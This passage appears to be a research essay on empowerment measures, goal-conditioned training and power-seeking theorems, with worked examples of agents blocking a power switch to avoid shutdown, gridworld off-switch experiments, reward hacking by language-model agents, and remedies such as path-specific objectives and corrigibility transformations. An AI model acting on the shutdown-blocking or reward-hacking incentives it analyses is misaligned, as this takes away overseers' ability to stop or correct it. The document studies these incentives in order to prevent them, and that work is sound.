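The unlimited growth with time comes from counting trajectories, because a flip then counts even if a later flip undoes it. E_S counts only final states. Within three steps the person can produce 64 switch settings, which is 6 bits, and with more time they can produce at most 128, which is 7 bits. The board still scores higher, but a longer horizon adds little. In an extreme version of the same problem, described by Salge and colleagues, a sensor records every action the agent has taken, so every state has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. A trajectory on the switch board is close to such a record.

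Restricting the measure to the goal features removes the error. If φ returns only the person's location, E_φ is zero when the doors are locked, and a robot that maximised E_φ would open the doors.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) report a result more favourable to full-state measures in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their robot maximises effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry about future states under the person's actual behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour. They proved that, for a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a high average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The hall violates the second assumption, because no goal distinguishes one switch setting from another. In Overcooked,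 a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, robots trained this way outscored a randomly acting helper in all three layouts, by 91 points to 69 in the most cramped one. Their partner was a simulated human, and the kitchen probably has far fewer things than the hall that can be controlled without affecting the goal, which here is the dishes.

Whether effective empowerment would favour the switch board depends on what the frustrated person does. Someone who keeps trying locked doors changes nothing and generates 0 bits, so effective empowerment would not favour the board. Someone who gives up and picks among the twelve actions at random generates about 7.9 bits of directed information in three steps, more than any behaviour could with the doors open. The theorem of Myers and colleagues assumes a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and such a person would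 choose at random if no action helped. They also acknowledge that options and goals can conflict in ordinary life. In their example, having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but a good assistant should not prevent it.

### Swapped buttons

The person in the hall could still signal with the switches, flipping switch 3 to show that they want room 3. The trajectory would then carry 2 bits of information about their goal, but they would be no closer to the room.

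The policy that swapped neighbouring cells had the same fault, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure it in a case with two equally likely goals. Suppose a machine has a button for each goal, and the person presses the button for the goal they want. The machine delivers that goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stalls in the same way whichever button the person pressed. An observer of the outcome learns the goal in 90 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, so the goal information is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped and the person presses the same button as before, the machine delivers the other goal 90 per cent of the time. The outcome identifies the person's goal just as often, so the goal information is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0 and the floor B falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Any quantity that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal has the same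 value for both machines, so it cannot guarantee any success.

People can sometimes correct the fault themselves by noticing the swap and pressing the other button. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (*First Contact*, 2022) had already pointed out that scrambling a keyboard's keys does not reduce the information that typed characters carry about keystrokes. Their remedy relies on people giving more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. They added a term for how much information the current state carries about the user's command, and tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze controls. The score predicted task success moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. A trained policy that swaps its goals consistently need not be erratic, so this remedy would not detect the swap, but a goal-reaching reward would.

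### How often the measures disagree by chance

The hall and the machine are deliberate constructions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead sampled random one-step situations in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. These situations averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal information. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the same state ranked first on both measures.

That figure reflects closer agreement than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest by likening it to a coin flip, since a random choice among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were also small. The state with the most goal information ranked, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. Agreement was weaker in larger problems. The rank correlation between the two measures fell from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

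Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, however, that the design favours agreement. Every outcome was a candidate goal, so these environments contained nothing like the switch board, and no outcome was mislabelled. The 57.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate agreement in a world with omitted features. Adding enough omitted features under the agent's control could reduce the agreement to zero.

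### The cup and the blind

In the table-top world, E_S is 8 bits from every arrangement if the agent has enough steps, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which every situation is equally good for an all-powerful agent. The agent does prefer some arrangements to others when it has few steps or when something can break.

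Suppose the agent must accept either a permanently jammed blind cord or the permanent loss of one of the eight cells the cup can reach. A jammed cord leaves 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 arrangements, or 7 bits. A lost cell leaves 8 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 224 arrangements, or 7.81 bits. A maximiser of E_S therefore keeps the blind working. It would give up three of the cup's cells to do so, and would be indifferent only at four. For an agent trained on the eight cup goals, losing a cell is worse, because each lost cell makes one goal in eight impossible, while the jammed cord leaves E_φ at 3 bits and doesn't reduce reward.

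If the blind has 16 heights instead of two, the conflict is as stark as in the hall. A working blind and a cup stuck in one cell then allow 8 × 1 × 2 × 16 = 256 arrangements, or 8 bits. A jammed blind and a freely movable cup allow 128, or 7 bits. An agent that maximises E_S now prefers the situation with the stuck cup, where seven of the eight cup goals are impossible.

The reward for cup goals depends on the blind if the blind affects the agent's control over the cup. For example, if the agent needed daylight to see the cup, a blind stuck closed would lower its success rate, so training would favour keeping the cord working even though no goal includes the cord.

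## What happens to the features that goals leave out

How training treats an omitted feature, such as the blind, depends on its causal connection to the goal features, and there are three cases.

Some omitted features have no effect on any goal, as with the lamp in the table-top world, where the goals concern the cup. Upstream features, such as the gripper, are those the agent can affect and that affect whether it reaches its goals. Tied features change when the goal features change, but changing them alone would not alter the goal features. For example, the wet ring that a damp cup leaves on the table is tied to the cup's position, since wiping away the ring does not move the cup.

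### Neither control nor protection

The reward is the same whether the lamp is on or off at the end of the episode, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to work the lamp or to leave it alone. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proved a more general result. If neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, then relabelling which outcomes harm that person changes neither the training steps nor the final behaviour. Likewise, a designer who privately wants the lamp left on gets the same policy as one who does not care.

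Discounting incidentally gives the features that goals leave out a little protection. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, a one-step detour to flip a lamp's switch reduces the reward by 5 per cent, so the best policy leaves the switch alone. But if the shortest route knocks the lamp over, the best policy takes that route, because going round the lamp would add a step and reduce the reward by the same 5 per cent.

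*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A longer route leaves the box where the agent can still push it back. Both learning algorithms tested learned to ignore this difference. The box fits two of the categories, because whether it blocks the way is upstream of the goal, while whether anyone can move it back afterwards has no effect on the goal. The categories therefore apply to particular facts at particular times rather than to whole objects.

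### Features that change along with the goal

The wet ring, like the coaster under the cup, carries as much information about the goal as the cup does. We can distinguish the ring from the cup by moving the ring and checking whether the reward changes. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a purer case, in which signals depended only on how much time had passed in the episode. No action could affect these signals, but they shared information with the agent's actions because the actions also changed as the episode went on.

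Features can also be linked because they compete for a resource. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that maximises some of the attributes a person values and ignores the rest, in a world where more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it is rewarded for.

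Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1.

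The theorem assumes that more of a rewarded attribute is always better. This isn't true of a pass/fail goal such as putting a cup in cell 3, which can't be met any further once the cup is there. The agent's incentive to use more shared resources should therefore stop once success is certain and immediate. Otherwise, it may still gain from using more electricity or table space to succeed slightly faster or more often.

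### A path from the decision to the reward

Upstream features are those that a reward-maximising agent has reason to control although no goal mentions them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to find them using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility (here, the reward) and a node for each other variable. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly affects.

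They define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by a thought experiment. Let the agent follow an optimal policy. Now give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's effects that bypass X stay as they were. Write U for the utility and U(X_d) for the utility in this imagined case. The incentive is present if

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy. In other words, it makes a difference to the agent's reward that its decision influences X.

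Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one choice of probabilities and rewards would create the incentive, though the actual probabilities and rewards may not. The diagram alone also can't show how strong an incentive is.

The theorem covers a single decision, and choosing a whole policy counts as one, so it applies to goal-conditioned training. In that training, the reward depends only on the goal and the goal features. The training program draws the goal before the policy acts, so the decision cannot affect the goal. Every path from the decision to the reward therefore runs through the goal features, and every variable on such a path is either a goal feature or affects one. So training rewards control only over the goal features and the features upstream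 of them. This limit is an inference from the theorem, and Everitt and colleagues do not state it.

The limit may not be very restrictive. The gripper, its motors, their power supply and the person who can switch it off are all upstream of the cup, so even a goal about one object can have many upstream features. The derivation also assumes that the agent cannot affect how the reward is computed. If the agent can move the camera that locates the cup, the camera is upstream too. If a person sets the goals and the agent can influence that person, a path does run through the goal, and the agent may gain by encouraging easy requests.

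The limit also does not apply to side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way without any incentive to control it, as with the wet ring. In addition, the limit describes optimal policies, whereas a trained policy may pursue a means out of habit. For example, the maze agents studied by Langosco and colleagues kept collecting surplus keys.

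### The power switch

Suppose the cup starts each episode on a shelf beside the row of cells. With probability 0.2, a person cuts the arm's power before it lifts the cup, leaving the cup on the shelf. The agent can prevent this by first blocking the switch, which takes one step. The discount is 0.95 per step, and the values below are fractions of what the agent would earn if nobody cut the power and it started moving the cup without blocking the switch.

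An agent that leaves the switch alone succeeds 80 per cent of the time, for a value of 0.8. An agent that blocks the switch always succeeds but takes one step longer, for a value of 0.95. A longer journey lowers both values by the same proportion. If a cell is five steps away, they become 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.62, and 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Blocking is therefore better for all eight cup goals, although none of them includes the switch.

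Blocking also increases control over the goal features. A policy that blocks the switch transmits all 3 bits, while one that leaves it alone transmits 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 bits on average, because the cup's position carries no information about the goal when the power fails.

The causal path runs from the policy to the switch, then through the power, the gripper and the cup to the reward. For the same path, the numbers determine whether there is an incentive to control the switch and whether blocking it is worthwhile. If the person cuts the power with probability 0.03, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.97, and blocking it is no longer worth a step. There is still an incentive by Everitt and colleagues' definition, which doesn't count the steps needed for control, because a switch that was already blocked would raise the value from 0.97 to 1. If the person can reach the switch but never cuts the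 power, the path remains but there is no incentive.

Now suppose the person cuts the power only after the episode has ended. The cut can no longer affect where the cup is when the reward is computed, so the agent has no incentive to block the switch, and doing so would only waste a step.

| When the person cuts the power | Path from switch to reward | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of blocking it |
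|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arm finishes, probability 0.2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Before the arm finishes, probability 0.03 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only after the episode | No | 1.00 | 0.95 |

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a general argument of this kind. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutdown before then makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This holds for each such goal separately, so the argument doesn't depend on what share of goals are easier to achieve with more options open. The agent won't necessarily resist, because blocking shutdown takes time. If the probability of shutdown is 0.2 and each step spent blocking it multiplies the expected value by 0.95, blocking is worthwhile if it takes up to four steps, but not if it takes five, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77, which is less than the 0.8 chance of avoiding shutdown without blocking.

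### Off-switches, keys and drawers

Several experiments have measured what agents do with features that their reward omits, though none of those below trained one policy on many goals.

One of Leike and colleagues' grids closely resembles the power switch. The direct route crosses a tile that freezes the agent in half of all episodes, and a button off that route disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports scores of 42 for the direct route if the agent isn't frozen and 38 for the route via the button. A frozen agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends at step 100. The direct route therefore averages −29, much worse than the route via the button.

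A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, although the button led to reward in the same way for both algorithms. The difference came from how they learn. The tile interrupts the agent by replacing its chosen action with another. Rainbow estimates the value of each action from what follows when that action is actually carried out, so the interruptions did not lower its estimate of moving forward.

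Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to four language models released in 2025, without explaining the rules. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, while GPT-5-mini scored −17.77. The Qwen model scored high by accident, because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it and, once frozen, concluded that it had picked the object up. An agent can't exploit a causal path it hasn't discovered, so its good behaviour may not last once it discovers the path.

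Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a direct test by varying whether a feature was upstream of the goal. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a key. The model picked up the key in every run when the key opened a door on the way to the goal, but in 17 per cent of runs when the door was removed, so most of the key-collecting depended on the key being useful.

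In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, slightly less often than the 75.5 per cent in the same grid without the key. Nobody had trained this model on the task, so its tendency to pick up the key presumably came from its earlier training, perhaps from text in which keys are usually useful.

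The reward may also depend on features that the designer believes it omits. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer and recorded how often it also pulled the upper drawer further open. They compared a reward from the simulator, which depended only on the middle drawer, with one from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against the instruction.

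With the simulator's reward, the share of runs that opened the upper drawer rose by 5.0 percentage points. Failed runs account for only 1.6 of those points, so the rest came from runs where the arm opened both drawers. This increase looks like a side effect of a more active arm. With Robometer's reward, the share rose by 15.7 points, because Robometer often scored opening the wrong drawer as progress. The instruction did not mention the upper drawer, but the reward depended on it, so the upper drawer was in practice a goal feature.

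### When the reward pays for the means

Some earlier experiments deliberately rewarded the connection between an upstream feature and a goal feature. In *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) divided the state of a simulated robot arm and its surroundings into a controllable part, such as the gripper's position, and a goal part, such as an object's position. The agent's only reward was an estimate of the mutual information between the two parts within an episode. An agent that never moved the object received no reward, because a position that never changes has no mutual information with the gripper's position.

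Without a task reward, the arm learned to reach for objects, push them, slide them and lift them off the table. During training, the estimated mutual information between gripper position and object position rose from 0.003 to 0.164, and the estimate for gripper position and object rotation rose from 0.017 to 0.461. When the arm was rewarded for mutual information between gripper velocity and object velocity, it learned nothing, and the estimate fell from 0.005 to 0.001.

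Zhao and colleagues let the designer choose which variables go in each part, and what the agent learned depended on that choice. When they chose the left and right wheels of a mobile robot as the two parts, the robot learned to balance and drive in a straight line. They also proved that their reward equals the mutual information between the agent's actions and the goal part, provided that each action produces a distinct gripper state. This links the reward to empowerment, although the reward measures this information under the current policy rather than its maximum.

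The published version, *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021), also reports the effect of adding this reward to two others, one for completing the task and one for information between goals and states. Success at pushing rose from 21 to 95 per cent, and success at picking up and placing an object rose from 4 to 49 per cent. A likely reason is that the arm can't learn much from a goal-reaching reward until it happens to touch the object. A goal-conditioned agent may therefore need control of the gripper long before it can learn that control from its own reward.

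But an agent rewarded for a means to its goal may never go on to reach the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The player must climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned function also rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Rewarding only the goal would not have had this effect, because the agent would have earned nothing by staying on the ladder.

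### Rewarding only some of the paths

Designers often can't make a useful feature irrelevant to the goal, as the power switch shows. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing the reward so that the agent gains nothing by controlling such a feature. They call part of the state, such as a person's political opinions, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence.

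Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action, such as leaving Z alone. The method scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

the return that a would bring if Z took the values it would have had under ā. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except through Z. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this removes the instrumental control incentive on Z.

For the power switch, let Z be whether the switch is blocked, and let the default be to leave it alone. An agent that blocks the switch still loses a step, but it is scored as if the switch still worked. Blocking then scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and leaving the switch alone scores 0.8, so the agent leaves it alone.

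Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1 point. A short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. If the person has already fallen into the river for another reason, the agent with the path-specific objective takes the short path. The method removes the agent's incentive to push the person but still lets it adapt to changes it did not intend.

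The calculation depends on an accurate causal graph. Suppose the agent could also stop the person by locking the door to the room, which takes one step. If the designer treats only the blocked switch as delicate, locking the door scores 0.95, so the agent does it. Holding the power at its default behaviour would deal with both routes, because both act through the power. But the designer has to know the routes to choose the right variable, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing such a graph is difficult in real settings. They add that experiments alone cannot determine these effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

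Luo and colleagues' remedy for the drawers resembles a simple version of this method. They scored each run again on images altered to show every object the instruction did not name in its starting position. With this reward, the share of runs that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points instead of 15.7, close to the 5.0 points under the simulator's reward. The alteration removes the upper drawer's direct effect on the score, but not any effect it has through the middle drawer. If pulling the upper drawer helped the arm open the middle one, the altered images would still show the middle drawer open, and the reward would still encourage pulling both.

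Other proposals concern only shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an agent that receives the reward it would expect after rejecting shutdown, even if it accepts, plus a bonus if it does accept. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes. Either approach could remove the agent's reason to block the power switch, but neither is designed for other upstream features, such as the person on the path to the ice cream.

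Removing the incentive to control a feature does not stop the agent from changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like. Even random recommendations changed the users' preferences somewhat. The method therefore protects a feature only if ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it. Reducing accidental changes requires something else, such as a penalty on side effects.

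## How the choice of features changes the share of goals that favour keeping options open

Blocking the power switch was the better choice for all eight cup goals, although none of them is about the switch. The power-seeking theorems are about such counts. They compare two of an agent's choices and give a minimum for the share of possible objectives that favour the one with more options. The original theorems count objectives over full states. There are far fewer goals over features, and depending on the features, the guaranteed share can be higher or lower, or there may be no guarantee.

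### Swapping rewards between states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from any reward function that gives each state a number. Swapping these numbers between states produces other reward functions, and the set of all such versions is called the original's orbit. Suppose the agent must choose between two branches, neither of which leads to the other, and the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that some swap of states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller branch into something it could do in the larger. Then at least half of the reward functions in any orbit make the larger branch at least as good a choice as the smaller.

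The proof pairs each version of the reward function that makes the smaller branch strictly better with a version that makes the larger branch strictly better. The second version is made by swapping the rewards in the smaller branch with those in its copy inside the larger branch, so the larger branch now offers everything that made the smaller one attractive. Different versions stay different after the swap, so the versions that favour the smaller branch can't outnumber those that favour the larger.

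For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, only the states it can settle in matter. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, while a running agent can settle in many states. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

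Their measure of power is the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from a given state. They prefer it to empowerment because empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and can miss control over intermediate steps. In one of their examples, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. They suggest that counting whole trajectories might fix this, but that kind of count also favoured the switch board over the open doors.

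Moving to the state with the higher measured power isn't always optimal. In a small environment with random rewards, one action led to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action was optimal with probability only 1/3, because it was a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem counts every permutation of rewards over states as a possible objective, which is a large assumption. In the table-top world, 32 of the 256 states satisfy the goal "cup in cell 3". Permutation can assign their rewards to any 32 states, which gives more than 10⁴⁰ reward functions. Eight of these are cup goals, and nearly all the rest reward an arbitrary list of arrangements that no designer would write down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation equal weight, although designers are more likely to specify some than others.

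Goals over full states are an exception. If a reward is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, permuting the states can move the 1 to any other state. The reward's orbit is therefore the set of all 256 full-state goals, and training that samples uniformly from this set uses each version equally often.

### Rewards that depend only on features

Turner later applied the argument to rewards that depend only on features, using a small grid of six cells. The agent starts in the middle and can stay in any cell or move along one-way paths. On the left, a blank cell leads to a cell with a triangle. On the right, another blank cell leads to a cell with a circle and a cell with a star. If the agent maximises its average reward, its best path depends on the cells where it can stay, of which there are two on the left and three on the right.

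With rewards over states, the three cells on the right contain one copy of the two on the left, so the theorem guarantees that at least 1/2 of the permuted versions favour going right. If the reward instead depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight for each shape and nothing for a blank cell, the blank cells no longer distinguish the branches. The left then offers a triangle, and the right offers a circle or a star. Each set of weights that favours the triangle has two counterparts that favour the right, made by swapping the triangle's weight with the circle's or the star's, so the guaranteed share rises to 2/3.

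*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the general rule that if every objective that favours the smaller set has n separate counterparts that favour the larger one, the guaranteed share of objectives that favours the larger set is n/(n + 1).

Much of the rise in the guaranteed share from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from the theorem counting only whole copies. If all the cells have different rewards, the best of the five cells outside the start is on the right in 3/5 of the permutations. The theorem guarantees only 1/2 because the three cells on the right contain just one whole copy of the other two. The actual share therefore rises only from 3/5 to 2/3.

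The share can change when the features are coordinates. In a second layout, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's x- and y-coordinates. Going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and to cells beyond it. If going up is strictly best, the weight on y exceeds the weight on x, so exchanging the two weights makes going right better than going up. There is only one such exchange, so the guaranteed share is 1/2.

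In a third layout, going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Exchanging the coordinates leaves (−1, −1) unchanged, so it cannot copy the left-hand cells into the right-hand branch, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left, and exchanging the weights changes nothing, so every version in that orbit favours the left. If both weights are 1, every version favours the right. Because the branches are mirror images, a designer who was equally likely to choose positive and negative weights would get each preference equally often, but one who always used negative weights would get an agent that always went left.

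The sign of the weights matters in larger environments too. Turner considered an agent whose reward in the strategy game StarCraft II is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. A positive weight on any resource gives the agent a reason to gather that resource and to survive. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing.

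Very coarse features can remove a strong tendency to keep options open. If there are a thousand ways to go on living for every way to die, rewards over states might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. But if the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are just two weights to swap, and the ratio falls to 1:1.

A sufficient condition for the argument to carry over from states to features is that relabelling the states and then reading the features gives the same result as reading the features and then relabelling them. If σ relabels states and τ relabels features, this means

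φ(σ(s)) = τ(φ(s)) for every state s.

In the grid of shapes, let σ swap the triangle cell with the circle cell and the two blank cells with each other, and let τ swap the words "triangle" and "circle". Applying σ to the triangle cell and then reading the word gives "circle", as does reading the word first and then applying τ. The two orders also agree for the other cells. In the third layout, σ would have to send (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but exchanging the coordinates of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), so the condition fails.

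Removing information from the reward can strengthen or weaken the tendency to keep options open. When rewards can depend on the whole history of observations and actions, Turner found no tendency to survive in a deterministic world. A fatal first move leaves as many possible sequences of further actions as a safe one, so for each objective that favours survival there is another that favours death. If rewards can depend on the history of observations but not on actions, the tendency becomes strong, because survival allows far more observation histories than death does. If rewards depend only on states, the tendency is moderate, because there are far fewer states than histories.

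### Counting goals instead of weights

A goal-reaching reward depends on whether the features match the goal, whereas the rewards in the grids were weighted sums of features. This makes no difference for shapes, because a weight of 1 on the circle and 0 on the others expresses the goal "reach the circle". With coordinates, however, no weighted sum of x and y on that grid expresses the goal of being at (1, 1). When rewards are based on matching, coordinates that identify every cell give the same goals as the cells themselves.

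The counts below are a worked example for the grid of shapes. Suppose the agent is switched off in the triangle cell and all goals on a list are equally likely. The three lists of goals are the six cells, the three shapes, and the two conditions "on" and "off".

| Goals | Need left | Need right | Need neither | Met while off | Met while on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cells | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
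| Three shapes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| On or off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among goals that require going left or right, the share that require going right rises from 3/5 with cell goals to 2/3 with shape goals. But the share of all goals that the agent can meet only while it is on falls from 5/6 to 2/3, and then to 1/2 with the last list. Switching from cell goals to shape goals therefore strengthens the preference for the larger branch and weakens the preference against being switched off.

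As with the cup kept near the middle of the row, the agent gains from favouring the larger branch only if it must choose before it learns its goal. If it must, and the shape goals are equally likely, it goes right, which gives it a 2/3 chance of success instead of 1/3. If the triangle is the goal in 60 per cent of episodes, it does better by going left, even though two of the shapes are on the right.

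The table-top world allows a similar count. Suppose switching the agent off leaves the room exactly as it is, so that a switched-off agent succeeds only if its goal is already met. One of the 256 full-state goals is met at the start, so 99.6 per cent of them require the agent to stay on. For the cup goals this share is seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, and for goals about the lamp alone it is half. In general, if all outcomes are reachable with certainty and each is an equally likely goal, the share is

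1 − 2^(−E_φ).

Reducing goal-space empowerment from 8 bits to 3 therefore removes little of the incentive to avoid shutdown. If the cup starts on a shelf beside the row, none of the eight cup goals is met at the start, so all eight require the agent to stay on. That is a higher share than for goals over full states, which include leaving everything as it is.

Leaving features out also removes some accidental protection. An agent trained on all the full-state goals has a reason to keep the blind's cord working that the cup goals alone would not give it. Similarly, the intact vase in Turner and colleagues' example keeps options open only if some objective depends on the vase. A smaller goal space can therefore leave the agent with nearly the same reason to avoid shutdown and less reason to be careful about the room, so it is not necessarily safer.

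### Agents that are not optimal

The counts so far assume that the agent chooses optimally. Turner and Tadepalli showed that this assumption is unnecessary if the agent's choice is retargetable, meaning that swapping values between outcomes can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either is killed by a ghost, survives and ends with a cherry, or survives and ends with an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the best outcome survives under four of the six assignments, and an agent that picks the worst also survives under four. An agent that chooses at random but favours better outcomes is more likely to survive than to die under four as well. They also considered a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth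 at least 3. It survives for certain under two assignments and with probability 1/2 under the other four. An agent that always chooses the ghost, whatever the values, is not retargetable and has no tendency to survive.

The choice of features limits this result in the same way as before. If the value depends only on whether Pac-Man is alive, the cherry and the apple must have the same value. That leaves two possible assignments of value, and the maximiser survives under one of them.

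Turner and Tadepalli state the limit explicitly: every exchange of values must produce another allowed objective. In goal-conditioned training, the allowed objectives are the goals on the training list. If the list for the grid of shapes contains only the triangle and the circle, the triangle has one counterpart, so the guaranteed share is 1/2 instead of 2/3, and if the list contains only the triangle, there is no guarantee.

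The tendency also depends on what the agent can learn to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward that gives a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of point values could make it leave. A better explorer can take the key in the first room or fetch a sword from a later room. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable and to show stronger tendencies.

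*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only the goals compatible with what an agent learned in training. As the agent gives more weight to later rewards, a larger share of these goals leads it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This count is closer to the problem of the cup and the coaster, where the training reward did not determine which of the two the policy was following.

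### What the counts can support

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion people usually cite them for. The argument for catastrophic risk needs a wide range of agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown is much weaker, since an agent may want to keep running to help people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at others' expense, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

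Counting features instead of states doesn't answer this objection. An agent that goes right because two of the three shapes are there keeps its options open without taking anything from anyone. Whether it would harm people depends on what it needs to reach its goals.

Thorstad's second objection concerns what counts as an option. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it might, for example, be counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could easily remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly the same, but Thorstad points out that the theorem relies on counting them separately.

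Counting goals by features makes that reply more defensible. Adding a thousand blank cells to the left of the grid of shapes gives 1,002 cell goals that need the left and 3 that need the right. There is still only one shape goal that needs the left and two that need the right, because φ returns the same value for every blank cell. But defending the reply this way means accepting Thorstad's main point that the number of states doesn't justify a prediction by itself. Any prediction depends on knowing which differences between states affect the objective.

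The third objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by permuting its objectives. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding more harmful options would increase the number of bad permutations without making the person more likely to have any of them. Thorstad expects the same to hold for an intelligent agent with reasonable training and some capacity to learn values.

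This objection is strong against the 10⁴⁰ permutations of a cup goal over full states, since almost none of them would ever be used in training. It is much weaker against the eight cup goals, because the training program uses all eight. When goals are drawn uniformly from a list, the share that favours an option is how often the reward favours that option in training. What the policy would do with an objective outside the list is a separate question. Turner now considers the feature analysis technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment because, as discussed earlier, a trained policy need not aim at its reward.

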